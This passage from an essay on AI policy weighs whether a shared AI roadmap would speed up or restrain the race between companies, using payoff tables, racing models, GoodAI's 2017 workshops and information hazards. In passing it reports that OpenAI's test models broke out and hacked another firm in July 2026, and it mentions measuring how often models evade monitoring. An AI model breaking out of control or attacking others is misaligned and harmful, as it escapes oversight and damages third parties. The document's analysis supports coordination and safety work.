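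A joint roadmap would therefore probably add little to the rivalry between today's companies. Any extra speed would come from suppliers being ready sooner and from new competitors taking the roadmap's date seriously.

### When a timetable could slow a race

Companies also race because they fear a rival is about to surprise them. A common timetable could reduce that fear by showing each company roughly when the others expect to reach a given ability. It could also include agreed points at which everyone stops for a check, for example before AI agents run research without supervision.

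A shared danger can change the payoffs that kept rival chip makers from slowing down. In the earlier example, each earned $60 million if both slowed down and $40 million if neither did. If only one slowed down, it earned $10 million and its rival earned $80 million. Now suppose they are AI companies, and that if either one races, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. The table gives one company's expected profit, in millions of dollars.

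| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 60 | 6 |
| Company races | 48 | 24 |

The company now does better by slowing down if its rival does, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Both outcomes are stable, as they were for the machine maker and the resist maker, and a public timetable could help the companies reach the one where both slow down, without any penalties. The company should slow down only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to do the same.

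In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result with a fuller model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. When the danger is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

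Gan is more pessimistic and expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail. The main difference between the two models is that Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole takeoff, while Fudenberg and Koh's watch each other and can respond at any time if a rival cheats. A roadmap is more likely to restrain companies if they can watch each other and respond in this way.

For this to work, the companies must first agree about the danger. In the example, a company whose leaders put the chance of disaster at 20 percent would expect $64 million from racing while its rival slowed down, so it would race. Public statements suggest that agreement is growing. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test models had broken out and hacked another firm, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies might have to pace development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).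 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In the example, common knowledge would raise a company's estimate of its rival above 60 percent.

The companies must also be able to check on one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that hid its work for six months could roughly triple its model's time horizon before its rivals knew. In September, Amodei and Altman committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Rivals would find out sooner if the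 evaluators could tell them what they found.

Restraint is also easier with few participants. In Gan's model, two racing companies use 11 percent of their compute for capability research, three use 50 percent, and four or five use the maximum the model allows. In the profit example, if any one of four rivals could spoil the agreement, a company would have to think each of them 88 percent likely to slow down, which gives about a 60 percent chance that all four do (0.88⁴). The participants also include foreign companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* quotes Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, as saying that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

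Even accurate information about rivals can make a race riskier. In the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes how rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn that they are close. Several leading AI companies release comparable models within months of one another, so a roadmap that published each company's position would risk encouraging them to cut corners. A roadmap that gave a single range for the whole industry would reveal less.

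### What GoodAI's workshops concluded

GoodAI's AI Roadmap Institute considered these questions when the race was much slower. The institute had mixed aims. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page gives its purpose as "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". On 10 May 2017 the institute took part in a session in Berlin on how to reach general AI fast, and on 29 May it held a workshop in Prague on how to avoid a race.

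The six people at the Prague workshop sketched possible futures as diagrams of who might do what, which makes their "roadmaps" closer to scenarios. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reports that the group favoured starting with cooperation that requires little of companies, such as joint safety research, and building trust from there. The group also suggested an anonymous "AI safety helpline", where developers could get advice without revealing what they were working on.

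The Prague group also saw a danger in predicting dates. If people keep announcing that general AI is near and it does not arrive, others may stop believing them and be unprepared when it does. A roadmap that gave ranges of dates and corrected them often would reduce this risk, because nobody's credibility would depend on a single year.

A larger group of 14 met in Tokyo that October. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership write that participants doubted whether avoiding the race was desirable, since competition can be useful, and preferred to manage or guide it. They thought companies could more easily form lasting alliances if they were open about their goals and plans and acted consistently. They also wanted a future in which coming second was acceptable, which fits Gan's model, where the contest for the prize is a large part of why companies keep racing.

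The Tokyo group worked on the assumption that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years, or around 2032. By July 2026 an OpenAI signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* was already describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) followed an imaginary company through three scenarios and concluded that a safety consortium was one of the keys to avoiding disaster. It added that finding incentives to cooperate remained one of the biggest challenges. The workshops' advice was sensible, but it came from small groups of interested people and assumes that companies want to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh's work is more useful on that point because it specifies when cooperation would be in the companies' interest.

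### What a list of missing pieces gives away

A list of AI's unsolved problems could help anyone who wants to solve them, including people its writers would rather not help. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. In the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, ten experts rated a question about the information hazards of AI forecasts at 4.17 out of 5 for importance, against an average of 3.83 for all questions. They also rated it more feasible to study than most questions, at 3.99. The question concerned forecasts, which a roadmap also contains, along with a list of what is missing. According to the study, people already shared much of their work on mapping AI's future only in private documents.

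The usual reply to the concern that a roadmap would speed up a race is that the leading companies already know what it would list. This is largely true of broad weaknesses such as unreliability and poor continual learning, which researchers discuss openly. But companies that are further behind would also read the roadmap, and they would learn most from the entries marked as solved, because they could stop spending money on the alternatives once they knew that an approach worked.

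Product launches reveal the same kind of information. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without giving details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on the method already, but o1 showed everyone that such a method existed. A roadmap would do more harm than a product launch if it revealed a promising approach before any company had released a model using it.

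The hazard is greater when a roadmap lists weaknesses in defence. A public entry about a kind of engineered virus that no laboratory can detect would help defenders decide what to build, but it would also help attackers choose a weapon. In computer security, researchers often tell the maker of a program about a flaw and publish the details only after a fix is available. A roadmap's editors could similarly publish the general need, such as faster detection of new viruses, and give the details only to the people working on it.

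### Whether agreed routes crowd out the others

The argument that a roadmap would narrow research begins with funding. Agencies and investors prefer projects that experts have endorsed, so they fund the routes in a roadmap, and researchers pursuing other routes struggle to get money.

Narrowing research can lower the chance of success even when the experts pick the best route. Suppose ten laboratories could all pursue one approach, with a 60 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds. If two switched to a less promising approach, the chance for the first might fall to 58 percent, while the second might have a 25 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.42 × 0.75, or about 69 percent. But laboratories and funders that want to back the approach most likely to succeed will all choose the first.

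Chip making offers some evidence that roadmaps narrow research. The 1992 roadmap covered only standard silicon circuits, and no edition included a section on emerging research devices, such as transistors made from carbon nanotubes, until 2001. Owen Williams complained that funding agencies too often paid only for the solutions the roadmap listed. None of the emerging devices has replaced the silicon transistor, so leaving them out may have done little damage. But a technology that received little money in the 1990s also had less chance to prove itself.

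A good idea could still succeed without the planners' support, as putting water under the lens of lithography machines did. That was cheap to try because it used most of the existing equipment. Narrowing research probably does more harm to ideas that need an entirely new set of complementary technologies, since no supplier will develop its part alone.

AI research has narrowed without any joint roadmap. Almost all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Companies chose transformers because they worked well and improved with scale. Chip designers and programmers then built tools to suit them, which made other designs harder to test. Despite its errors, the 2019 community roadmap would have led funders to support a wider range of work than the companies did.

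A public roadmap for AI could therefore broaden research if its editors looked for routes that companies neglect. GoodAI had this aim when it advertised its Berlin session as a way of "avoiding local optima and fashionable trends". (A local optimum is a design that is better than similar designs but worse than some very different one.) If the editors listed several rival routes, they would also need to say what result should lead a funder to switch from one to another, or the list would give no guidance on spending.

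### A roadmap for protective work only

A roadmap could limit these risks by leaving out capability targets and covering only safety, defence and measurement. It would not give companies a new level of ability to beat or suppliers larger orders to fill. But some safety work also makes AI more capable or easier to sell. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgements, partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT.

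Companies can also respond to safer AI by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept to the same speed. But they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps level with safety can then move faster. Both models support a safety roadmap, although in Gan's it would not end the race.

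Measurement could do the most to help companies restrain themselves, because they cannot keep to an agreed pace without knowing what the others are doing. But companies already compete over some measures, such as the time horizon, and a dated target for one of these would set them racing to beat a date again. They have less reason to compete over how often their models evade monitoring or how much of their research AI does.

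*Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools for pacing AI research. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now. A roadmap could list those tools, such as a way for inspectors to verify how a company uses its compute without seeing its models, and give the date each is needed. If the verification tool takes two years to develop and a laboratory starts this month, it will be ready in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's date for an automated researcher.
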